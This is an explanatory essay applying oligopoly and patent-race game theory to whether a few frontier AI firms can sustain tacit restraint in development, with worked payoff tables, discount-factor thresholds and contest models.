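# Tacit Coordination and Winner-Take-All Racing among a Few AI Firms

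## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each has to decide how fast to develop better ones while watching the others. Economists have two well-developed theories about small groups of rivals in this position, and the theories lead to opposite predictions.

One idea comes from the study of oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. Sellers who compete in the same market year after year risk future profits if they cut prices now. When there are only two or three of them, each soon notices who has cut prices and can retaliate. So prices can stay high without any agreement. By the same reasoning, a small group of AI firms should find it easier to slow the pace of development than a large group would.

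The other comes from the study of patent races and contests. In a contest, firms spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize, and none of them gets that effort back. Suppose the prize is very large, most of it goes to whoever arrives first, and a competitor is a few weeks behind. A firm that slowed down would probably lose. A firm with one opponent also has more reason to compete hard than a firm with twenty, because it has a better chance of winning.

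### An exchange at Davos

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, discussed artificial general intelligence on stage at Davos, meaning AI that can match people across more or less all mental work. Hassabis said it might be good to go slightly slower than either of them was predicting, so that society could get it right, but that this "would require some coordination", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Amodei, who expected faster progress, said he preferred Hassabis's timelines. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. Amodei said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The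 world’s too busy to help* reports that on another panel, Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked if he would advocate a pause that every company and country joined.

Retellings of the exchange usually simplify it. Transformer and the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, both quote Amodei as saying of a slower pace, "I would prefer that", but Hassabis is the speaker in the Forum's transcript and in a separate transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). That misattribution is harmless. It matters more that Amodei's remark about enforceable agreements concerned China. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips there, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", which he was very confident the two of them could work out.

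Both competitors wanted a slower pace, and one of them thought their own rivalry was the easy part. Minton Beddoes ended the session by telling them they could do something about it. The two theories differ on whether they could do so without a contract or a regulator.

### The firms, and what holding back would consist of

A frontier firm is a company whose best models are at or near the most capable available. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the leaders of all four big laboratories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, headed by Elon Musk), publicly endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. The laboratories' models are not equally capable. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 on the October 2026 version of a composite index of model capability. Google's Gemini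 4 Argon scored 50, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

Points on an index don't convert neatly into time, and this kind of index leaves out models that companies are still training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

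For such a firm, restraint means advancing capability more slowly than it could, or spending more on safety than its own interest dictates. It can start a training run later, test a finished model for longer, delay the release, or give safety work a larger share of its computing power. For example, in November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Alignment is the work of making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend.

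Some of this is hard to see from outside. A rival would want to know, as one reader of StanislavKrym's post did, whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

The firms themselves now use the word "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says it means taking adequate time to align and safeguard models and letting outside evaluators confirm this, not halting training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level get built in a given jurisdiction. The shared idea is that capability should advance no faster than safety work.

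A firm can exercise some restraint alone. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith calls one version of this "burning a lead", in which a firm that is ahead uses its lead to work on safety and still isn't overtaken. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) The size of the lead limits how long the firm can delay. If it is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up half its lead. If it delays beyond the full three months, it is dropping out of the race, and the firms that stay in go on creating the danger. This limit is why there is interest in restraint by several firms at once.

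### Number, closeness and prize

Talk of "the AI race" tends to run together three facts about an industry that can vary separately.

The plainest factor is the number of firms, which affects how easily each can monitor the others and how much of the market each has to protect. How close the firms are to each other in progress is a separate factor, since two firms that are two years apart are hardly racing, while ten firms could be level. Closeness makes each week matter more, because when rivals are level, a week can decide who leads.

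The size of the prize is the least certain of the three. At Davos, Minton Beddoes tied the winner-takes-all view of AI to whether models will "close the loop", meaning build their own successors with little human help. If they do, a small lead might grow until nobody can catch up. Otherwise, AI may turn out more like an ordinary technology, in which followers copy and compete. Hassabis called fully closing the loop an unknown. By September, Amodei was writing that AI's help in building the next generation of AI had sped up progress drastically since the summer. That is evidence of a faster race, but it doesn't settle whether the winner would keep the prize, since several firms could speed up together.

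### Two tables

Game theorists boil such situations down to payoffs. Take two equal firms, A and B, in a market worth 100. Each chooses either to hold back or to race. If they make the same choice they split the market 50–50, and a firm that races alone takes 80 and leaves its rival 20. Now add a danger. If anybody races, there is some chance of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits, and the chance is the same whether one firm races or both do, because the most advanced model is what creates it. (Fudenberg and Koh make the same assumption.)

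If the chance of disaster is 20%, every payoff that involves racing shrinks by a fifth. Each cell lists A's expected payoff first.

| Disaster risk 20% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 16, 64 |
| **A races** | 64, 16 | 40, 40 |

If B holds back, A does better by racing (64 against 50). If B races, A again does better by racing (40 against 16). B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 40, although each would get 50 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only equilibrium, which means a set of strategies where no firm can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium is not necessarily the best outcome for the firms.

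Now raise the chance of disaster to 50% and leave everything else as it was.

| Disaster risk 50% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 10, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 10 | 25, 25 |

If B races, A should still race, since 25 beats 10. But if B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, because the bigger share isn't worth the risk of losing everything. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after the story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both firms hold back and one in which both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it is more than 60% sure that B will.

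The game switches from one type to the other when a firm can expect to earn the same from racing against a restrained rival as from restraint. If the risk of disaster is *d*, this happens when 80(1 − *d*) = 50, or *d* = 37.5%. The threshold is this high because the firms in the example care only about profits. If their owners, who presumably want to stay alive, count a disaster as a further loss of 100, the equation becomes 80(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 50 and the threshold falls to about 17%.

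The choice of table matters because the two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a sincere promise isn't enough, because each firm gains by breaking it even when it fully trusts the other. Something has to make breaking the promise unprofitable. In the stag hunt, neither firm wants to cheat a partner that is really holding back, so each needs assurance that the other is.

### Which table fits AI?

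Writing about Davos in Transformer, Shakeel Hashim described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, each preferring to slow down but none willing to do it alone. Fudenberg and Koh start from much the same quotations but reach a different conclusion. In their model, when the risk is low relative to the profit from further progress, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too, so the problem becomes coordination. They also assume that the hazard never falls as technology advances, so the same two firms could begin in something like the first table and be in the second some years later.

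Carlsmith argues for the stag hunt with an example about two countries. In it, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if your competitor does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If your competitor is rushing, you have a case for rushing too, because the risk is a little lower if you win and you get a world more to your liking. If your competitor isn't rushing, doing so yourself adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and it is easy to think no victory is worth that. He adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a player who announces that the others will obviously defect gives them a good reason to do so.

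What Hassabis and Amodei said fits both readings. In both tables, each firm prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, so its chief executive could truthfully say he would welcome a pause that everyone joined. Nobody asked either man what his firm would do if it knew its rivals had stopped and nothing bound it to stop too, though the answer would help distinguish the two readings.

The firms also need not all be playing the same game. Suppose A believes the risk is 50% and B believes it is 20%. B races whatever A does. A would hold back if B did, but it can see that B will race, so it races too. One sceptical firm is therefore enough to cause a race. Carlsmith also considers a harder case, in which a player thinks the danger is not real and would not want a joint slowdown even if offered one. The stag hunt seems the better description for firms whose leaders mean what they say about catastrophe,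 but it describes the industry only if all the leading firms share that view.

### Tacit, explicit, and the weight of the future

An explicit agreement is an exchange of promises. Tacit coordination is mutual restraint without such promises, and it lasts because each firm expects its rivals to respond if it stops holding back. The distinction matters to competition lawyers, and Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". It matters less to game theorists, because if no court or regulator will enforce a promise, firms keep it only when doing so already suits them, and the same is true of a tacit understanding. Talking can still help firms in a stag hunt settle on the better of the two equilibria.

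Both kinds of coordination differ from the "race to the top" that Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which rivals copy a company's safety practices because recruits and customers reward them for it. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This may well work, but only for practices that benefit the firm adopting them, and a firm that gives up a lead doesn't benefit from that step alone.

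Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is worthwhile only if rivals can respond in the future. Economists measure how much the future counts with a discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If each round is a year and the discount factor is 0.9, a profit of 100 is worth 90 today if it comes next year and 81 if it comes the year after.

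Suppose A and B play the game in the first table every year, ignoring that a disaster would end it. A firm that races while its rival holds back gets 64 that year instead of 50, a gain of 14. If the rival responds by racing every year from then on, the firm then gets 40 a year instead of 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, the yearly loss of 10 has a present value of 90, far more than the gain of 14, so the firm does better to hold back. It races if the discount factor is 0.5, because the present value of the loss is then only 10.

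## How repeated competition can sustain restraint, and why fewer firms make it easier

Racing gains firm A 14 this year and loses it 10 in every later year. If *δ* is the discount factor, those later losses have a present value of 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*). A is indifferent between holding back and racing when this equals 14, which happens when *δ* is 14/24, or about 0.58. This is the critical discount factor, the least weight firms can put on the future and still sustain restraint.

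The same calculation works for other payoffs. Let C be a firm's profit per round when everyone holds back, D its profit in the round when it breaks ranks, and P its profit per round once the others retaliate. The critical discount factor is (D − C)/(D − P). It rises when breaking ranks is more profitable and falls when retaliation cuts profit further.

In this example, B plans to hold back as long as A does and to race forever after A's first breach. Game theorists call this a grim trigger, the least forgiving kind of trigger strategy. For it to deter A, B has to notice the breach, and A has to lose more from the retaliation than it gained from the breach. B must also be willing to retaliate when the time comes. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) stress that last condition in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, because a threat doesn't deter if it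 wouldn't be carried out. ("Tacit collusion" is economists' usual term for tacit coordination.) B's threat is credible in the 20% table, where racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

### Counting the firms

Suppose *n* firms sell the same product at the same unit cost, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all of them charge the monopoly price, each earns 1/*n* of the monopoly profit. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole market for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm earns a profit again. With the monopoly profit set at 1, C is 1/*n*, D is 1 and P is 0, so the critical discount factor is 1 − 1/*n*.

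More firms make restraint harder because each firm gains more by cheating and loses less afterward. If firms split a monopoly profit of 100 equally, a cheating firm gains 50 and then loses 50 a round when there are two firms, but gains 80 and then loses only 20 a round when there are five.

In many industries, firms decide how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything sells. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, lists the profits for this case when demand is a straight line. Putting those profits into the formula above gives a critical discount factor of (*n* + 1)²/((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*).

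| Number of firms | Critical discount factor, firms set prices | Critical discount factor, firms set quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The number of firms matters less in the right-hand column because a firm that cheats can't take the whole market. As it expands its output, the price falls, and its rivals keep selling what they have made. Retaliation also gets harsher as the number of firms grows. If firms split a monopoly profit of 100 equally, a return to ordinary competition cuts each firm's profit from 50 to about 44 when there are two firms (a loss of 11%), and from 20 to about 11 when there are five (a loss of 44%). When firms compete on price, retaliation can't get harsher because it already wipes out all profit, however many firms there are.

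AI development looks more like the quantity case. When one company speeds up, its rivals don't immediately lose all their customers. Unless a small lead decides the whole market, going from two firms to five should therefore matter less than 1 − 1/*n* implies.

The thresholds in both columns are low. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if firms discount the future only at the rate of interest, *n* price-setting firms can keep prices up whenever the interest rate per round is no higher than 1/(*n* − 1). With yearly rounds and interest at 10%, eleven firms could do so. Yet Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, inferred from European merger decisions that the Commission considers tacit collusion rare and expects it mostly in markets with two firms of roughly equal size. Impatience therefore can't be the main obstacle to tacit collusion in other industries.

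### Many equilibria

Part of the explanation is a result that game theorists knew in the 1950s, before anyone had published it, and so named the folk theorem. Roughly, if players are patient enough, a game that repeats without a known end has an equilibrium for almost any division of payoffs that leaves each player better off than the others could force it to be. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a version with discounting and credible threats, for payoffs above those of the one-round equilibrium. In 1986 Fudenberg and Maskin extended it to a wider range of payoffs. (This is the same Drew Fudenberg who now models AI races with Andrew Koh.)

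The theorem shows that restraint can last, but it allows almost any other outcome too, so it does not predict which one firms will reach. In the game between A and B, permanent restraint is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.58. An arrangement in which both firms hold back one year and race the next is also an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.76. Permanent racing is an equilibrium at every discount factor, because a firm that holds back alone earns 16 a year instead of 40. The lecture notes *Analysis of supergames* point out that in the price-setting game, any price between cost and the monopoly price can last under the same condition, a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/*n*.

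Passing the threshold therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) call the condition necessary for cooperation, and note that the factors thought to help collusion don't reliably predict where cartels appear, though the cartels that get caught may not be typical. Davies and Olczak report that prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very unequal size, whereas the Commission associates tacit collusion with two equal firms. They warn that the evidence is indirect. One plausible reading is that talking lets larger and more unequal groups of firms settle on an arrangement they would never have found without communicating.

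### Settling on one equilibrium in silence

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without communicating. He asked a group of people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he reported that most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other answers would have worked as well, but these stood out, and each person expected the other to see that. Schelling called such answers focal points. In an ordinary market, a focal point might be last year's price, a round number, or an equal split.

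Ivaldi and colleagues think that focal points are harder to find when there are more firms, especially unequal ones, although they concede that there is little research on this. They add that even when firms can see what everyone else does, those with different products may not know what counts as a breach. For example, they may not know whether a Christmas promotion or a better product amounts to a price cut.

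This problem would be severe for frontier firms. A complete stop is the easiest form of restraint to recognise, but also the most expensive. A rule such as "no faster than safety work can keep up" is sensible but includes no number, and two honest firms could disagree about whether further training of an existing model breaks it. A delay of a stated length, such as Anthropic's six weeks, at least gives rivals a figure they could match.

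### Symmetry, entry, frequency and growth

Ivaldi and colleagues study the other conditions mostly by changing one feature of the two-firm price game at a time and seeing how far the critical discount factor moves from 0.50.

Unequal firms find restraint harder. A firm with a small market share has more customers to win and less to lose, so if one of two firms has 30% of the market, the threshold rises to 0.70, higher than for three equal firms. A firm with lower costs or a better product is also hard to discipline, because it would do reasonably well in a price war. This suggests that in AI, both a laggard with little to protect and a leader that its rivals can't hurt much would threaten restraint.

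Sometimes a group can persuade its least patient member to show restraint by giving it a larger share of the market. Suppose that three firms share a market and two of them have discount factors of 0.8. Those two can give the third as much as 60% of the market and still prefer restraint themselves, and that share is enough to make the third prefer restraint if its discount factor is at least 0.4. The equivalent among AI firms might be to let the most impatient one stay in front.

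New entrants undermine restraint because they reduce the future profits that make it worthwhile. If there is a 50% chance each round that an outsider will enter and compete profits away for that round, the threshold for two firms rises to 0.67. The cost of training a frontier model keeps most outsiders away. But Chinese developers are not far behind, and a joint slowdown by American firms would give them time to catch up.

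Growth makes restraint easier to sustain as long as no new firm enters. If profits grow by 25% a round, future profits matter more relative to present ones, and the threshold falls to 0.40. Vasconcelos shows in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* that growth can have the opposite effect when it attracts an entrant, because the prospect of entry can make cheating beforehand more attractive. The AI industry is growing, but it also has potential entrants just behind the frontier, so growth could make restraint either easier or harder.

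Firms that compete often can retaliate quickly. If two firms compete only every second period, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain restraint rises from 0.50 to 0.71. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among the makers. A bulk order makes each contract worth more and delays the next one. Large training runs are somewhat similar, since a firm starts few of them and each one matters a great deal.

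### Why drastic innovation undermines restraint

In Ivaldi and colleagues' example of innovation, two firms are keeping prices high. In each round, there is a probability *ρ* that one of them makes a discovery so good that it drives the other out of the market. Each firm is equally likely to be the one that makes it.

The value of the discovery does not affect whether a firm gains by cheating on prices. The firm has the same chance of making the discovery either way, so the prize adds the same amount to the payoffs from cheating and from restraint. Shared profits and price wars, however, matter only while both firms are still in business, and both survive each round with probability 1 − *ρ*. The firms therefore behave as if their discount factor were *δ*(1 − *ρ*), which raises the threshold for *δ* to 1/(2(1 − *ρ*)). Once *ρ* reaches 50%, no realistic amount of patience is enough to sustain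 restraint.

The more firms there are, the lower the chance of a decisive discovery must be for them to sustain restraint. With *n* firms the condition becomes *δ*(1 − *ρ*) ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. If the discount factor *δ* is 0.9 and the yearly chance of a decisive discovery *ρ* is 10%, the effective discount factor is 0.81, and up to five firms can sustain restraint. At 20% it is 0.72, enough for three firms but not four. At 40% it is 0.54, enough for only two.

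Even this is too optimistic for AI, because the firms in the example coordinate on prices while discoveries arrive at a fixed rate. Frontier firms would coordinate on the rate of discovery, so a firm that cheats would improve its chance of winning, and the prize would no longer cancel out when comparing cheating with restraint. In the game between A and B, with a discount factor of 0.9, a breach gains A 14 and costs it 90. Suppose the breach also adds 8 percentage points to A's chance of a prize worth 1,000, which is ten years of the whole market's profits. That adds 80 to the gain, and A races because the total of 94 exceeds the cost of 90.

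However, if mutual restraint makes a decisive discovery less likely, the firms can expect to keep competing for longer, which makes restraint more worthwhile. If the yearly chance of such a discovery falls from 40% to 10%, the effective discount factor rises from 0.54 to 0.81. Whether this outweighs the bigger temptation depends mainly on the size of the prize.

Ivaldi and colleagues also consider collusion on research and development and judge it "very unlikely", because firms can't easily monitor each other's research and its results are uncertain and slow to arrive. They are nearly as sceptical about collusion in markets with strong network effects, where customers want to use what other customers use, because competition there tends to become winner-take-all. These are serious objections to tacit restraint in AI, but they concern research that threatens only competitors. A firm that believes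 it might be building something catastrophic has another reason to slow down, which their models leave out.

### Breach, round and punishment in AI

A price cut is a distinct event, and it works only if customers know about it. Speeding up AI development is a matter of degree and happens mostly inside the company, so rivals may learn of it late or misread it.

AI development has no natural rounds, so a round here means the time a rival needs to notice a breach and respond effectively. A shop can match a lower price the next day, but an AI company may need months to answer a better model. The basic model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has no rounds. Two firms watch each other continuously and can change speed at any moment. Both pace themselves by advancing in step with safety research, and if either departs from that path, both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh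 prove that this threat, known as a grim trigger, sustains pacing exactly when each firm prefers permanent pacing to permanent joint racing, provided the danger is low enough that racing remains the best reply to racing. The condition is this simple because a firm that cheats gets no head start, whereas any delay in detection would give it one and restore the temptation to cheat.

Price cuts are also easy to reverse, while a firm can't unlearn how to build a better model. AI capability is like factory capacity in this way, which Ivaldi and colleagues treat separately. If demand is flat and plants never wear out, rivals have no way to punish a firm that has already built a large plant. When demand grows or plants wear out quickly, firms have to keep building, which gives rivals more chances to respond. AI probably falls between these two cases, because the knowledge behind a model lasts but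 the model itself is soon out of date.

The comparison between price wars and AI racing is weakest on punishment. A price war hurts the firms but benefits their customers, whereas AI firms that punish a racer by racing hurt themselves and may increase the danger for everyone. In the two tables, a second racer adds no risk. Suppose instead that it does, and that the risk is 50% when one firm races alone. The firm left behind expects to earn 10, and by retaliating it would get half the market if no disaster happens. If it cares only about profit, retaliation is worthwhile unless it pushes the risk above 80%. If its owners count a disaster as a further loss of 100, the limit falls to 60%, so the more a firm fears catastrophe, the less credible its threat to race is.

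A related problem arises even without extra danger. After A has cheated, it can propose that both firms return to restraint, and B would rather do that (50 a year) than race forever (40 a year). But if A expects B to agree, the threat of permanent racing won't deter it from cheating. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) shows that in many games the prospect of such a bargain reduces how much cooperation threats can sustain.

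But companies can retaliate without racing. Ivaldi and colleagues cite a case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a particular rival's vessels. An AI company could similarly cut its prices in the racer's most important market, which would cost both companies money without advancing the frontier.

Another option is for the firm that raced to hold back while its rival catches up. In the 20% table, A would hold back for a year while B raced, and then both would return to restraint. B earns 64 in that year, so it has no reason to forgive A early. A earns only 16, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it does better to accept the penalty than to refuse and face the same one a year later. If B really is behind, the danger may not rise, since B would only be catching up to a system that A had already built.

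## How a race for a single prize drives effort up

Every punishment described in the last section happens in a later round. A race for a single prize may have no later round, because one success can end it. Progress also accumulates, so when one firm speeds up, rivals can't erase its gain just by matching its new speed.

Economists first studied such races with models that leave accumulation out. Each firm makes one decision, which is how much to spend on winning.

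### Buying a chance of winning

The simplest model works like a raffle. In the contest that the economist Gordon Tullock described in 1980, each firm chooses how much to spend and doesn't get that money back, whether it wins or loses. Its chance of winning a prize worth *V* equals its share of total spending. If firm A spends 30 and firm B spends 10, A has a 75% chance of winning.

Suppose a firm spends *x* while its rivals together spend *Y*. Its expected profit is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. One more unit of spending adds *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² to its expected winnings, so it keeps spending until that gain falls to 1. If all *n* firms are alike, *Y* equals (*n* − 1)*x*, and each firm spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*².

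| Number of firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25*V* | 0.50*V* | 0.25*V* |
| 3 | 0.22*V* | 0.67*V* | 0.11*V* |
| 4 | 0.19*V* | 0.75*V* | 0.06*V* |
| 10 | 0.09*V* | 0.90*V* | 0.01*V* |

Each firm spends the most when there are two firms. A firm with no rivals needs to spend almost nothing, and a firm with many rivals improves its odds only slightly with each extra unit of spending.

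For the firms, most of this money is wasted. Two firms that each spent a tenth as much would still have an even chance of winning. If they competed for a new prize every year, they could keep spending down through trigger strategies, in which each firm holds back until another cheats. With spending close to zero, each of *n* firms would earn about *V*/*n* a year. A firm that cheated could win nearly the whole prize by spending very little, but retaliation would then cut its profit to *V*/*n*² a year. Low spending can therefore last only if the firms' discount factor is at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.67 for two firms and 0.75 for three. With only one prize, the firms have no later contest in which to retaliate.

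The general version of the formula, in Konrad's *Strategy in Contests* (2007), raises each firm's spending to a power *r* before calculating the shares. With a higher power, a small lead in spending improves a firm's odds by more. Two equal firms each spend *rV*/4, so when *r* is 2, their combined spending equals the full value of the prize.

In the extreme case, the firm that spends the most is certain to win. Economists call this an all-pay auction. It has no equilibrium in which firms spend predictable amounts, because a firm that knew its rival's spending would either spend slightly more or spend nothing. Two equal firms therefore choose their spending at random, with every amount between zero and *V* equally likely. Each spends *V*/2 on average, and neither expects a profit. With *n* equal firms, each spends *V*/*n* on average, so expected total spending is *V* for any number of firms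 from two up.

This result holds only if the firms are equal. If one of two firms values the prize at 100 and the other at 50, they spend 25 and 12.5 on average, much less than either valuation. With more than two firms, expected total spending can also depend on which equilibrium they play. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries show this in *The all-pay auction* (1996) for a case where one firm values the prize most and two others tie for second.

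So in both contests, each firm puts in more effort when there are fewer firms, and in Tullock's, total effort also falls. Whether total effort or effort per firm matters more for AI depends on the source of the danger. If every laboratory's work adds its own risk, total effort matters more, and a merger that takes the field from three firms to two helps. If the danger comes mainly from how hard the leading firm pushes, the same merger does harm, because it raises spending per firm from 0.22*V* to 0.25*V*.

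### When effort also buys speed

A raffle is drawn on a fixed day, but spending more on research also brings the discovery forward. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm makes one payment at the start, which buys it a constant chance per year of making the discovery, called a hazard rate. If A's hazard rate is 0.2 a year and B's is 0.1, the expected wait for the discovery is a little over three years. Tullock's formula, with hazard rates in place of spending, gives A a two-thirds chance of making it.

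Loury found that when more firms compete, each invests less, but total effort rises, so the discovery comes sooner. He also found that each firm invests more than is good for society, because it ignores how its effort reduces its rivals' chances. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a similar model in 1980.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed one assumption and reversed the result on effort per firm. In its model, a firm pays as it goes and stops paying once any firm makes the discovery. An extra rival still lowers a firm's chance of winning, but now it also shortens how long the firm has to pay. More rivals also make it less valuable to remain in the race. Because a firm that succeeds gains the prize but gives up the value of remaining in the race, this increases its gain from succeeding and gives it more reason to finish quickly.

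Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, objects that the two results compare different things, a lump sum in one model and a rate of spending in the other. For example, if the prize is worth 1, there is no discounting, and a hazard rate of *x* costs *x*²/2 a year, Lee and Wilde's model gives these figures.

| Number of firms | Hazard rate per firm | Expected length of race, years | Expected spending per firm | Expected total spending |
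|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

With more rivals, each firm works harder during the race, but the race is so much shorter that each firm spends less in total. This pattern in spending is the same as in Tullock's contest and Loury's model. The hazard rate column seems more important for safety, because a firm working faster has less time to check what it is building.

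AI companies have both kinds of cost. They commit to data centres long before they know who will win, which is close to Loury's lump sum, while salaries and electricity are running costs that they can stop. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether another competitor would make each existing firm work faster, although it is much clearer that the industry as a whole would.

### Getting ahead and staying ahead

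None of these models has a leader, because a firm's hazard rate depends only on its current effort. A firm that has failed for ten years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. Vickers therefore doesn't regard them as models of races.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which a firm's chance of discovery grows with its experience, and the prize is big enough to reward one firm for doing the research but too small for two. A head start of a single day is then enough to keep a rival out. The firm that starts first will also be first to reach the level of experience at which continuing is profitable whatever the other does. From then on it will never quit, and its rival can expect only losses. The rival can foresee this, so it doesn't enter. This preemption happens even though the late starter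 would have had almost as good a chance of making the discovery if it had competed.

Preemption is this extreme only if the follower can never get ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways the follower could do so. One is luck. If the research has two stages, a less experienced firm may still finish the first stage before its rival, and the former leader may then give up.

The other is secrecy. In the third model, each firm learns what its rival did only after the period ends. Firms advance one or two steps per period, and sprinting, or taking two steps, costs more than twice as much as taking one. When the firms are level and near the finish, both sprint. A firm one step behind sometimes drops out and sometimes sprints, hoping to catch up while the leader takes only one step, and the leader sometimes sprints to prevent this. A firm two steps behind drops out, and the leader slows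 down. A bigger prize makes no difference once the gap is two steps, but it makes level firms start sprinting further from the finish. The shorter the delay in observing rivals, the smaller the gap at which a follower drops out.

Vickers and Christopher Harris got a similar result from a race in which the firms take turns to move and luck plays no part. If one firm is far enough ahead, the other gives up and the leader proceeds at its own pace. Whether a firm is far enough ahead depends on each firm's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research, so a firm further from the finish can still make a closer one give up. An incumbent that only wants to stop a newcomer from winning has an extra advantage.

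No single firm seems to have settled the frontier AI race in this way, since Google is still competing even though its best model scored eight points below Anthropic's on the index described earlier. Either the prize is large enough to support several racers, or followers can make good money without winning, or followers think they can leapfrog the leader. The last explanation would fit an industry where companies largely hide their next models until release.

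### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

Vickers's thesis also includes a race that combines luck with visible progress. Two firms compete for a prize worth *V*, which goes to the first firm to complete a set number of steps. A firm's effort is its hazard rate for completing the next step, and the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, as in the example above.

| Steps left for leader and follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
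|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.667*V* | 0.667*V* |
| 1 and 2 | 0.378*V* | 0.250*V* |
| 1 and 3 | 0.170*V* | 0.069*V* |
| 2 and 2 (level) | 0.359*V* | 0.359*V* |
| 2 and 3 | 0.308*V* | 0.190*V* |
| 3 and 3 (level) | 0.299*V* | 0.299*V* |

When both firms have one step left, their combined effort is more than twice as high as when one firm leads by one step, and more than five times as high as when it leads by two. Being close to a rival can also affect effort more than being close to the finish. For example, if the follower has three steps left, the leader works harder with two steps left than with one.

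The reason is that, in this model, each firm's effort exactly equals what it would gain from its next success. When both firms have one step left, each firm's position is worth 0.33*V*, and finishing raises that to *V*, a gain of 0.67*V*. If one firm is a step ahead, its position is already worth 0.62*V*, so finishing gains it only 0.38*V*. The follower's position is worth 0.08*V*, and drawing level would raise that to 0.33*V*, a gain of 0.25*V*. The leader's extra effort helps protect its lead. It wins about 80% of the time from one step ahead and about 94% from two.

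Nobody knows where the finishing line in AI is, so another of Vickers's models may fit the AI race better. In this model, which he compares to a tug-of-war, the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of steps ahead. Effort is again highest when the firms are level. The leader's chance of completing the next step first is 2/3 when it is one step ahead, 4/5 when two ahead and 8/9 when three ahead. Harris and Vickers (1987) show in *Racing with Uncertainty* that, in one-dimensional races of this kind generally, the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder as the gap closes.

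A lead can also make the leader work harder. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) studied a two-stage race in which firms discount the future and pay a fixed cost to stay in. Completing the first stage gives a firm a reason to slow down, because it has less competition to fear, and a reason to speed up, because it is nearer the prize. In most of their simulations in which the follower stayed in, the leader sped up and the follower slowed down. If the follower then caught up, both worked harder than before. The leader now had more to lose and the follower had more to win, and each also sped up in response to the other.

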